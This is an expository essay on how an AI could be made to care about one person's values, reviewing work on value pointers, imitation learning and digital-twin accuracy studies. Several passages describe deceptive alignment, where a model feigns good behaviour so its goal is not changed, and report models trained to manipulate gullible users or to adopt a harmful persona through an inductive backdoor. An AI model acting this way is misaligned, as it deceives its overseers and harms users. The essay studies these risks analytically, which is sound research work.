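If something other than its mother is there, a chick imprints on that instead. Konrad Lorenz, the biologist who made imprinting famous, hatched goslings in an incubator, and they followed his boots (*Attraction to Motion*, 2005). For *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* (2026), researchers kept each chick for a day with seven red plastic balls, which is known to create a strong social attachment. The innate cue that attracts chicks is no more selective, since untrained chicks also approach a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, and points of light that move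 like a cat.

Engineers could copy this design by making sure that Alice is the only person an AI meets while its attachments form. They would have to control those conditions very well, because the AI could attach itself to her voice or her account instead. Even a perfect copy would do only part of what Alice needs. Imprinting picks out an individual hen and makes the chick want to stay near her, but it doesn't make the chick try to find out what she wants.

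### Can genes refer to a learned concept?

Alice can worry about her brother while he is in another city and she can't see or hear him. A thought sets off her concern, so her innate drives must somehow connect to concepts she learned.

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't make this connection directly. He compares them to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of "tree", but before training nobody knows which of its circuits will hold the concept or in what form. The same problem applies to the genome if the cortex starts out with random connections, as Turner thinks likely. Genes can wire a detector for cute faces to the retina, because retinal cells are in predictable places, but they can't wire a fear circuit to the thought of death, because nothing fixes in advance where in the cortex that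 thought will be.

Genes could specify where to look for a concept if concepts formed in similar relative positions in everyone. Turner objects that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in them, yet they still care about other people.

Turner concludes that either the problem has a solution that engineers could copy, or the genome solves it in some way they can't copy, or the genome cannot directly refer to most of the concepts people care about. He favours the last. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022.

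One critic answered that genes could find a concept without specifying where it is in the brain. They might encode a few rough examples of trees and, once the brain has developed, connect a drive to whichever neurons respond most strongly to the examples. Another suggestion was a face detector that stores the face a child sees most often and links it to reward. Turner accepted that genes could produce such a detector, but doubted that it would locate the concept of "family".

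Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it can teach about safe AI, has worked out a mechanism along these lines. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate circuits. Fear of spiders shows how the two could connect:

1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to a skittering shape and makes the child jittery.
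2. At the same moment, the child's cortex is representing the spider in its own learned terms.
3. A third circuit, the predictor, learns which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany the jittery reaction.
4. Later, someone says there is a spider behind the child. The detector sees nothing, but the predictor recognizes the thought and sets off the reaction.

The genome doesn't need an address for "spider", because the predictor finds the concept by correlation. The predictor's output always arrives at the same place, so innate circuits can use it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking train a similar predictor, which signals that a person is thinking about someone else.

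He also proposes a way for Alice's innate circuits to register her brother's feelings. When this signal is active, her attention to her own bodily sensations briefly drops. Any feeling her cortex represents at that moment is likely to be his, and the steering part can respond to it. On this account, the same circuit produces compassion for people she likes and spite towards people she hates.

The evidence for these ideas varies a lot. Decades of experiments support the two processes in chicks. Turner's claim is an inference from how brains develop, and one critic thought it overlooked that evolution could have tied the cortex to older circuits it had already built. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens but asked for evidence that it reaches abstract concepts. Byrnes calls his background assumptions, the innate detectors and the predictors rock-solid, and feels "pretty good" about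 the part on attention and empathy. He describes his account of specific social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best, and can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for "another person" might be.

His sketch of imprinting also underestimates how flexible chicks are. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests that a predictor learns the mother's appearance between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then stops learning permanently, though he says he hasn't read the literature deeply. McCabe reports that chicks trained on one coloured ball came to prefer a second after long exposure to it. In later experiments, the preference for the first object eventually returned.

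A similar choice would arise for an AI, whose predictor could either stop learning at some point or continue. If it stops, it may no longer recognize Alice's brother when he is old, or when she thinks about him in new terms. If it continues, the AI can come to care about anything that sets off its crude detectors often enough.

If Byrnes is broadly right, his account supports Wyeth's guess that a pointer is short. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. But evolution took a very long time to find the short program, and the program doesn't reliably produce what Alice wants from an AI. Some people don't care about their brothers, and those who care often disagree with a brother about what is good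 for him.

### A sentence as a pointer

People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) long argued that alignment is very hard, partly because human values are complex. A function that scores outcomes as people would has to cover a huge number of considerations, and leaving out even one could be disastrous.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have weakened this reason. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, so a programmer who needs a function that scores outcomes can write a line of code that describes the outcome to GPT-4 and asks how good it is. The instruction "Ask the model what Alice would want" is 35 characters long, about the same length as Alice's coordinates in space and time.

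Barnett distinguishes such a function from an AI that merely understands human values. An AI might understand them and lie about them, or say nothing, but anyone can call the function and use its answer. He says MIRI never expected AIs to lack this understanding, but did expect a usable function to be hard to obtain, and he claims that obtaining one has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

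The main reply is that having the function does not make an AI care about it. Beliefs and preferences also differ in how mistakes get corrected. Suppose an AI wrongly believes that Alice wants to sell the house, and so predicts that she will call an estate agent. When she doesn't, the AI has a reason to change its belief. But if the AI itself prefers that she sell, her failure to call an agent doesn't show that its preference was mistaken. An AI can therefore become very good at predicting Alice without coming any closer to wanting what she wants. Barnett said he was uncertain how hard it is to give an AI the right motivation.

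Critics also doubted that the function is good enough. GPT-4 recommends calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But a powerful planner would use the function to compare futures that nobody has discussed, and would look for the one that scored highest, even if its score was a mistake. Some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". The term can mean what people say when asked, which GPT-4 reproduces fairly well, or what they would conclude after much longer reflection, which nobody can check.

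Barnett seems right on the narrower point that there is now less reason to think a rough, usable description of ordinary human values would require a huge list. This helps less with Alice in particular than with people in general. GPT-4 learned from text by millions of people, and unless some of it was about her, "Alice" means only what the user has typed about her so far. The sentence also doesn't identify the physical person, because anyone with access to the account can type "I am Alice, and I want to sell the house."

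### Internalized goals and goals that point

If an AI's motivation comes from training, it could end up with Alice's values in either of two forms. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe both in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider trained systems that search for actions that serve a goal of their own, and ask how that goal could come to match the objective the engineers trained for.

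In internalization, training writes the objective into the system's own goal. An AI that had internalized Alice's values would want her brother free of pain and the house kept, even if it forgot that she existed. In what Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment, the system learns about the objective as part of its world-model, and training adjusts the goal to point to that part of the model. This AI would want whatever Alice wants according to its model of her, so if she no longer wanted the house kept, only the first AI would need retraining.

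Learning from text favors the pointer. The system's world-model already contains a great deal about what people want, because it needs this to predict them, so a second copy inside its goal would be redundant. But a third kind of system, one that is deceptively aligned, uses the same knowledge. It does what its trainers want only so that they won't change its actual goal.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that training has to refine a pointer repeatedly. At first the AI's goal might refer to what Alice says. This fails when she misspeaks, so training shifts it to what she means. That fails when she has misread a bill, so training shifts it again, to what she would want if she had read the bill correctly. Each correction applies to fewer examples than the last and improves the score less, so training pushes toward it more weakly. A deceptive system doesn't need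 these corrections, because it works out what will score well in each case, and it can have any goal that gives it a reason to act accordingly.

The argument depends on the pointer having to change each time. If the pointer refers to a concept in the world-model, better knowledge can improve the AI's behaviour without changing its goal. A nurse who wants her patients to recover doesn't need a new motive when she learns about a new drug. So the argument is strongest if many slightly different concepts lie close to "what Alice wants", and weakest if natural concepts have gaps between them, as researchers studying natural latents hope.

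The deceptive system also has to acquire more than the comparison suggests, because it must know that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current task. Turner's argument about the garden applies here too, since a system that already cares about the right thing by the time it understands its training gets good scores without deceiving anyone. All of these descriptions also assume that the system's goal is separate from its beliefs. A language model has no obvious place where such a goal is stored, so it may not fit any of them well.

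### What researchers find inside language models

Experiments can test part of this by looking for representations of people inside a model and changing them. Most of this work concerns characters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a working hypothesis that it calls the persona selection model. Under this hypothesis, a language model learns to simulate a huge range of characters by learning to predict text, and later training selects one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

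Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for traits such as malice and flattery in two small open models. They instructed a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, recorded its internal activity during both sets of answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding it while the model was writing made the trait stronger. When they trained a model on new data, how far its activity moved along this direction correlated closely with how strongly it later showed the trait.

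Such directions also matter far from the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters, and could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting it. The narrow training seems to have changed the model's representation of the character it was playing.

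An experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) comes closest to a pointer in the strict sense. They trained a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, each harmless and not enough on its own to identify him. The model took on his persona and behaved badly in general. Together, the facts identified him among the people the model had learned about, and the model adopted his views even though the facts didn't describe them. Ninety similar facts about Alice would identify nobody, because the model has no detailed representation of her.

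Models also represent their users, though coarsely. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues read a chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class from its internal activity, and changed its answers by changing those estimates. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback must also have represented something about their users, since they learned to single out the gullible 2% and manipulate them. Finding that a model represents someone therefore tells us little about what it uses that representation for.

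A model can also drift from the selected character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped a few hundred characters in several open models and found that the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual assistant. In conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, a model tended to move away from the assistant and behave more strangely. Keeping its internal activity within the normal range made it more stable.

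Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* presents characters as an especially tractable way to influence how models behave in unfamiliar situations. These results support that view by showing that a short intervention can reach a rich concept inside a model and change its behavior far outside its training examples. But the concept in these experiments is a trait or a type of character, and none of them gave a model the lasting aim of finding out what one particular user values and serving that.

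### Would a trained character stay good as it became more capable?

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but still expects it to fail for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Bostock describes a language model as learning human values through a pointer to a character largely modelled on some kind of person. But no text describes how a real, benevolent superintelligence behaves, so the pointer has nothing to refer to at that level of capability.

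Bostock compares a language model to a betting market to explain why character training works so well today. Each trader has a rule for predicting the next word, and traders with simpler rules start with more money. By the end of the first stage of training, the traders who predict human writing well hold most of the money. A few examples of helpfulness then only have to move money between traders who are already rich, so the model easily picks up a human idea like helpfulness.

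Large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming rewards whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. The model's character can still influence which options it thinks of and which it chooses. For example, if a baby is between a friendly robot and the coffee machine, the robot either never thinks of kicking the baby aside or rejects the idea. But a superintelligence would face choices that depend on concepts no human has, and the training data doesn't show how a kind person would judge them.

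People who became more intelligent would also have to extend their values to new concepts. Bostock thinks they would do it by a different process, and that two different processes are unlikely to arrive at the same values. Bostock compares this to someone firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and a friend later shooting an arrow at the same wall, where the arrow will probably miss the paint. Bostock doesn't claim to know exactly how people form their values, only that they don't do it through reinforcement learning on programming problems.

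One reader pointed out that people have no examples of kind superintelligences to follow either, so enhancing human brains might also damage people's values. The reader therefore objected that it is unfair to compare trained characters with an ideal, unspecified way of growing up. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it only makes the human route look worse, without making the trained character safer.

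Another reader expected more continuity, because a model doesn't suddenly notice that it is superintelligent and start to guess how a superintelligence would act. In this reader's view, the motives that training has strengthened will mostly persist, so the greater danger is a character that was only displaying virtue and stops when it has enough power. In a further reply, the reader said that current models seem to treat the rewards for individual tasks as fairly separate from long-term aims, and suspected that engineers could train an excellent programmer to support many different visions of the future. If so, more training on programming need not distort a model's values much. This evidence comes from systems much less capable than the ones Bostock is worried about.

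Other replies tried to avoid the problem. Developers could aim for trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, a kind of character the training data does contain, and let them work out how to make more powerful systems safe. Such a researcher might conclude that nobody knows how and refuse to continue. Bostock expects that a company would then retrain it, and that the drive most likely to survive in Claude is to write code for Anthropic. One reader thought that developers would still want models that reason accurately, and that such models would at least say, when asked, that continuing was dangerous.

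According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI doesn't have to want the same long-term future as people do. It mainly has to reject the opportunities to go rogue that it actually encounters, and its motives for doing so need not be especially human. This requires much less than having all of Alice's values, and an AI that met the requirement could look after her savings without sharing her view of the house. It would still have to learn her view from her, and refusing to go rogue doesn't ensure that it wants to learn it.

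Bostock's argument is about what further training does to a character, so it also applies to a model of a real person. Suppose engineers made a faithful copy of Alice and then used reinforcement learning to make it better at investing. The copy would start with her values, but it would then develop through a process she never experienced.

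## How well does imitation learning model an individual?

Further training could spoil a faithful copy of Alice, but engineers first have to make one. Wyeth says he can see how to do this, and imitation learning does look more like ordinary engineering than searching for a pointer does. Nobody can observe Alice's values, but developers can record her decisions. They already know how to train a program to predict such records, because they train language models in much the same way. They can measure progress by hiding some of her decisions from the program and checking how well it predicts them.

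### One training cycle

Let s_t be what the program sees before Alice's decision number t, such as a letter, her bank balance and the date, and let a_t be what she then does. The program π gives each possible action a probability, π(a | s_t). Behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, looks for the program with the lowest log loss:

L(π) = −Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

The loss is a sum over every recorded decision. A decision adds nothing if the program gave probability 1 to what Alice did, and it adds more as that probability approaches 0.

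Suppose the record contains a gas bill that is due in two weeks. The program assigns a probability of 0.7 to Alice putting it in a drawer, 0.2 to her paying it at once and 0.1 to her disputing it. She paid at once, so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The next time the program is given the bill, it might assign a probability of 0.22 to her paying at once, for a loss of 1.51.

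The software repeats this many times, on batches of decisions. Now and then the engineers test the program on the decisions they hid. If the loss keeps falling on the training decisions but starts to rise on the hidden ones, the program is memorizing the record, and the engineers stop training.

Log loss also penalizes false confidence. Suppose Alice immediately pays seven out of ten bills like this one, and the record doesn't show why she treats the other three differently. A program that gives immediate payment a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A program that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because it is badly wrong three times out of ten. No program with this information can average below 0.61, so a fair test of a copy must account for how consistently Alice decides.

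The loss covers what Alice does but not which letters she receives. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle to his plan is making sure the program sees everything outside her that affects her decisions. Otherwise it has to model the rest of the world to predict her. He expects that giving the program all this information will require a very carefully constructed environment, and he isn't sure how difficult that is in practice. Alice's ordinary life isn't such an environment. She may have paid the bill because her sister phoned that morning and told her to.

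### How one mistake leads to others

A program that predicts Alice's records well can still do badly once it acts, because its own actions affect what it sees next. Alice pays her bills, so her records contain few letters from debt collectors. If the program misses a payment, it gets such a letter and has few examples of how Alice would respond, which makes another mistake more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Let T be the number of decisions and e the probability of a mistake at each one while the copy is in the kinds of situation Alice's records cover. In the worst case, a mistake spoils every decision after it, which could be nearly all T decisions if it happens early and only a few if it happens late. The expected number of bad decisions is then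 on the order of eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is about eleven months at three decisions a day, the copy would make eT = 1 mistake on average if mistakes had no effect on later decisions. But the general bound, eT², is 1,000 mistakes, so it doesn't rule out a copy that gets every decision wrong.

The exact number of bad decisions depends on how mistakes spread. If the first mistake makes every later decision bad, the copy makes about 368 bad decisions on average, although it has a 37% chance of making none. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the formula for a milder case, in which a second mistake cancels the first. The average in that case is about 284. To bring eT² down to 1, engineers would have to reduce e to one in a million.

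Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train in several rounds, letting the learner influence the situations in which the expert demonstrates what to do. Ross and colleagues turned this into a simpler procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". For Alice it would work like this:

1. Engineers train a copy on her records.
2. They let the copy act, and note every situation it gets into.
3. Alice tells them what she would have done in each of those situations.
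4. They add her answers to the records, train a new copy on everything, and go back to step 2.

The records now include letters from debt collectors along with Alice's replies. Let e be the copy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if Alice takes over immediately afterwards. The expected extra cost is at most ueT. With u = 1, this bound is 1 instead of 1,000.

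The remedy works well when mistakes are easy to repair. A late payment costs a small fee, so u is small. But if the copy sells the house, Alice may not be able to undo the sale. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where mistakes are harmless. Alice's copy would have to make its mistakes with her money, or in a simulation that could generate plausible letters. She would also have to answer many questions, because the number of rounds the theory requires grows almost in proportion to T. The procedure does let her make some of the decisions herself in the early rounds, when the copy is worst.

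### When the length of the task stops mattering

The eT² bound comes from counting mistakes one decision at a time. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that log loss can do better. Adding up the logs over a series of decisions gives the log probability of the whole series, so training also controls how closely the copy matches Alice over the entire run. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy's expected shortfall is at most roughly

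R log|Π| / n

where R is the most a whole run can be worth, |Π| is the number of candidate programs and n is the number of recorded runs. T does not appear. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Length also made little difference when transformers generated text, although those results were less clear-cut.

The theory requires that one of the candidates behave exactly as Alice does. The program also has to use the same parameters for every decision, because the bound grows with T again if each decision has its own parameters. If each decision can have its own cost, R is proportional to T, so the expected cost grows linearly, as it does with DAgger at its best. People who don't always decide the same way are harder to imitate. When each decision can have its own cost, the expected cost of imitating them can unavoidably grow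 with T², though it grows linearly if mistakes can be repaired.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate programs, asking the expert for corrections has no advantage over training with log loss on recordings alone. They think corrections probably still help in practice, but that existing theory is too coarse to show why.

A more basic problem is that n counts independent runs, and Alice has only one life. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states a version of the guarantee that can be used to calculate how much data she would need. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to pick her out among the candidate programs, and the result of each run is scored from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing that the copy scores less than 0.1 below Alice would then take about 1.4 million runs. At one run a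 day, she would have to record herself for about 3,800 years.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and neural networks often learn from much less data than such guarantees require. Still, it suggests that engineers should start from a program that already predicts how people in general behave, so that Alice's records only have to show how she differs from them.

If none of the candidates behaves exactly as Alice does, the error again depends on the number of decisions, T, even with log loss. A program's distance from Alice can be measured as the squared distance between their probabilities for whole runs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the best candidate is at a distance of 0.001, training can produce a program at a distance on the order of 0.001 × T. For 1,000 decisions that is on the order of 1, and the program may have little in common with her. In principle other methods avoid this,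 but any method that adds up a separate loss for each decision has the same weakness. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

Alice would probably be in this position, because a common cause is that the expert knows something the learner doesn't. The copy never heard her sister's phone call, for example. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce this part of the error. Engineers would need to record more of what she knows, or use a class of programs that can represent more of how she decides.

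Imitation errors can be worse when the actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out if nobody touches the controls. In their proof, the recordings fit two possible systems with two different experts. The learner can't tell which system it is in, and any way of matching the recordings destabilizes one of them.

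The proof applies to programs that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. In simulations, programs that planned several actions at a time or chose among varied responses did better, which may explain why roboticists already use them. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both these broader recordings and planning several actions at a time. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if small disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in errors. These results matter more for a copy that drives Alice's car than for one that pays her bills, since paying a bill is a discrete choice.

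### Tests on real people

These theorems don't show how much a record reveals about a particular person. To find out, researchers give a language model information about someone and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They often call this kind of model a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds twins from socio-economic data, describes every twin as lossy by design, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

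The best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), covered 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, starting with their life story, and produced transcripts of about 6,500 words. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated the main measures two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a participant said and imitates them. The researchers left the answers to the test questions out of its input and dropped any test question that overlapped substantially with an interview question or another survey question.

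The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family:

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
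| A smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The useful range runs from 59.3%, which a model can reach without knowing anything about the person, to 79.5%, where people's own inconsistency begins to matter. The interview and surveys together cover about two thirds of that range. This is good evidence that a few hours of data can give a model information about an individual that her age, sex, race and politics do not.

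An earlier version of the study reported a higher figure, 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this was the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy when they retook the survey, not the share of answers the agents got right. The correction is reasonable, because nobody should expect a copy of Alice to agree with her more often than she agrees with herself. But it also makes weak methods look strong. In the revised study, always giving the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, and dividing that by the participants' 79.5% gives a score of about 75%.

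The later hours of data seem to add less than the first. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten, and evidence from which the model could infer answers to roughly another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

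The results were very different for the games, in which participants decided how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pool. Participants were fairly consistent, with an average difference of 0.21 between their two attempts on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude's predictions were off by 0.27 when it had only demographic facts and by 0.29 when it also had the interview and surveys, so the extra information didn't help. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players also stayed closer than the real ones to the choice that earned the most money.

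Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. For a system that manages Alice's savings and her gifts to relatives, the games are arguably a more relevant test than the survey.

### A larger record and a harder test

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected even more structured data and made it public. Their 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions over four sessions totalling almost two and a half hours. The questions measured personality, reasoning, knowledge and attitudes to risk and money. The researchers gave a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, each person's answers and had it predict that person's responses to 17 other tasks, mostly classic experiments on errors of judgement.

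The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random answers and 81.7% for the participants when they repeated the tasks. The twins' score was therefore about 88% of the participants' own. The researchers tried more than a dozen variations, including a larger model, summaries of each person, step-by-step reasoning and some fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). All scored between about 68% and 72%.

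This scoring gives partial credit for near misses. If people's true answers spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the lowest option scores 50%, and always choosing the middle scores 75%. A twin with 72% accuracy can therefore contain almost no information about the person it models.

A larger set of tests with the same data suggests that this often happens. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given all of a participant's hundreds of answers about personality and preferences scored 0.748 on average. Twins given only the participant's demographic details scored 0.746, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629.

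This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who found that detailed information added 12 points. The tests differ in their models and scoring, among other things, but the choice of questions is the most likely explanation. Interviews and attitude surveys cover many of the same topics as the General Social Survey, while *Funhouse Mirrors* tested the twins on studies unlike the data used to build them. Park's results for the games fit this pattern. If it holds in general, a record of how Alice pays bills would help a copy pay more bills but would be less useful for predicting what she would do with an inheritance.

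### The average person and Alice

A model can predict a population very accurately and contain no information specific to Alice. Suppose 60% of people in her position would keep the family house. A model that predicts 60% is exactly right about the group, but it doesn't show whether Alice would keep the house or sell it. Conversely, a model that predicts "keep" for each person is right for 60% of them but wrong about the group, because it implies that nobody sells.

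*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) deals only with groups. Its system predicts how a group's answers to a survey question will be distributed, without using interviews or records of individuals. On new questions from kinds of survey it had seen in training, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.6% when the national figure is used as the prediction. These predictions are useful for planning a campaign or a new bus route, but they aren't evidence that the system could predict an individual's answers.

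*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than models that psychologists had designed for the task.

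Centaur's input includes each new participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, so it can adapt to that person to some extent. But it has no interview or life history, and the main test does not compare it with the same person's choices on another day. The result is strong evidence that one model can learn how people in general behave across many kinds of experiment, but much weaker evidence that it can copy an individual.

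Park and colleagues tested more directly whether a simulation reflects the particular person. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation given no information about any individual. With demographic facts alone, Claude's simulation matched the generic one 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, it matched the person more often (73%) than the generic simulation (64%).

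Even so, some traits of the underlying model remain. In Twin-2K-500, about 45% of the participants at least somewhat supported more deportations, while 74% of their twins opposed them. When participants saw a misleading number before estimating how many African countries are in the United Nations, their estimates tended to drift towards it, but nearly 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Toubia and colleagues describe this as a failure to "unlearn" facts. A copy of Alice that knows tax law better than she does may prepare better tax returns for her, but it is not predicting what she would do herself.

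All these studies also compare recorded answers over a few weeks. *Identity from the Outside* points out that such tests don't show whether a copy could pass for the person in conversation, especially with people who know them well. Alice needs the likeness to last for forty years, and the paper adds that these tests don't show whether it would last.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Medicine already has a version of Alice's problem. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them, mostly relatives, tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time.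 They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

A model therefore doesn't need to be very accurate to match the people who make these decisions now. The same three researchers suggested in 2007 that a simple rule might be enough. The rule assumes that most people want treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In an early test, it predicted patients' preferences about as well as their relatives did. But the rule describes the average patient, so it consistently chooses wrongly for someone with unusual wishes, even when a relative might have chosen correctly.

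Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a more personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune a language model on what a patient has written and on records of earlier decisions, to predict what that patient would choose. This is the same design as Alice's copy, applied to a narrow set of decisions. They argue that the idea is feasible and ethically attractive, but they do not measure how accurate such a model would be.

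One result from Twin-2K-500 gives some reason for caution. Participants were asked whether they would accept a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but would protect them from a flu with a 10% chance of killing those it affected. About 45% refused, but only 4% of the twins did. Even if every twin that refused belonged to a person who also refused, the twins gave the wrong answer for about nine in ten of the people who refused.

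Toubia and colleagues also found that the twins rated a surgeon's decision more favourably than people did, and wondered whether the twins' answers are generally biased towards trusting doctors. A model with this bias could predict most choices correctly, because most patients accept most treatments, but still be wrong about the minority who would refuse. Relatives make mistakes too, but a hospital that used one model for everybody would repeat the same kind of mistake across patients. Even if a model's prediction were accurate, it would still be unclear whether its answer should count as the patient's decision.

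### Sideloading and Wyeth's warning

Some people already try to copy themselves with a prompt. One participant in the 2025 discussion described "sideloading", a rough form of uploading in which a language model imitates a person from a very long description, called a mindfile. The participant had published a mindfile for anyone to experiment with, and found the results surprisingly good for the resources involved. Another participant thought today's leading models could already emulate someone to some degree from enough conversations, diaries and photo albums.

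Neither gave a measure of accuracy, and a model that writes in Alice's style and remembers the name of her first dog will seem like her whether or not it would sell the house. Park's study is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of sideloading. Its results suggest that a long prompt can capture much of what people say about themselves and their opinions, but less of how they act. Style may also matter less than it appears to. When the researchers replaced the interviews with bullet-pointed summaries that kept the facts but not the person's style of speaking, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell by less than one point.

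Wyeth warned against building the imitation from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. He thinks that fine-tuning one on a person is unlikely to produce an emulation that generalizes properly, and that prompting one is worse. He also worries about what would happen if the imitation went wrong, because a foundation model can know and do many things the person can't. He wants to start from scratch instead, since a program that learns only from the person probably wouldn't begin much smarter than they are.

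Following that advice means losing a major advantage. A foundation model can learn something about a new person from two hours of conversation only because it has already learned from millions of others. A program without that background has to learn about language, money and family life from Alice's records alone. Wyeth hopes that data from the person's brain would make up much of the difference. But Park, Toubia and their colleagues all got their results by prompting or fine-tuning language models, so their accuracy figures provide little evidence of how well Wyeth's method would work.

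## Does the imitation hold in situations the person never faced?

Alice's records can't show what she would do as a program. Her copy may read ten thousand letters in an hour, run on several computers at once, or control more money than she has ever had. The critic who doubted Wyeth's plan expected problems in such situations, because learned systems often fail on inputs unlike their training examples. Wyeth replied that this is a tractable learning problem.

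*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a post proposing an alignment plan, argues that people meet new tasks with the same brain they used for the old ones. A program that simulates a person's brain should therefore respond to a new situation as that person would, though the argument initially ignores the fact that brains learn. A program that predicts the person by some other method could match every record of their behavior and still act differently in a new situation. Other plans have the same weakness. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers a plan in which engineers briefly train an AI to act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, and the AI has to keep doing so far outside its training data.

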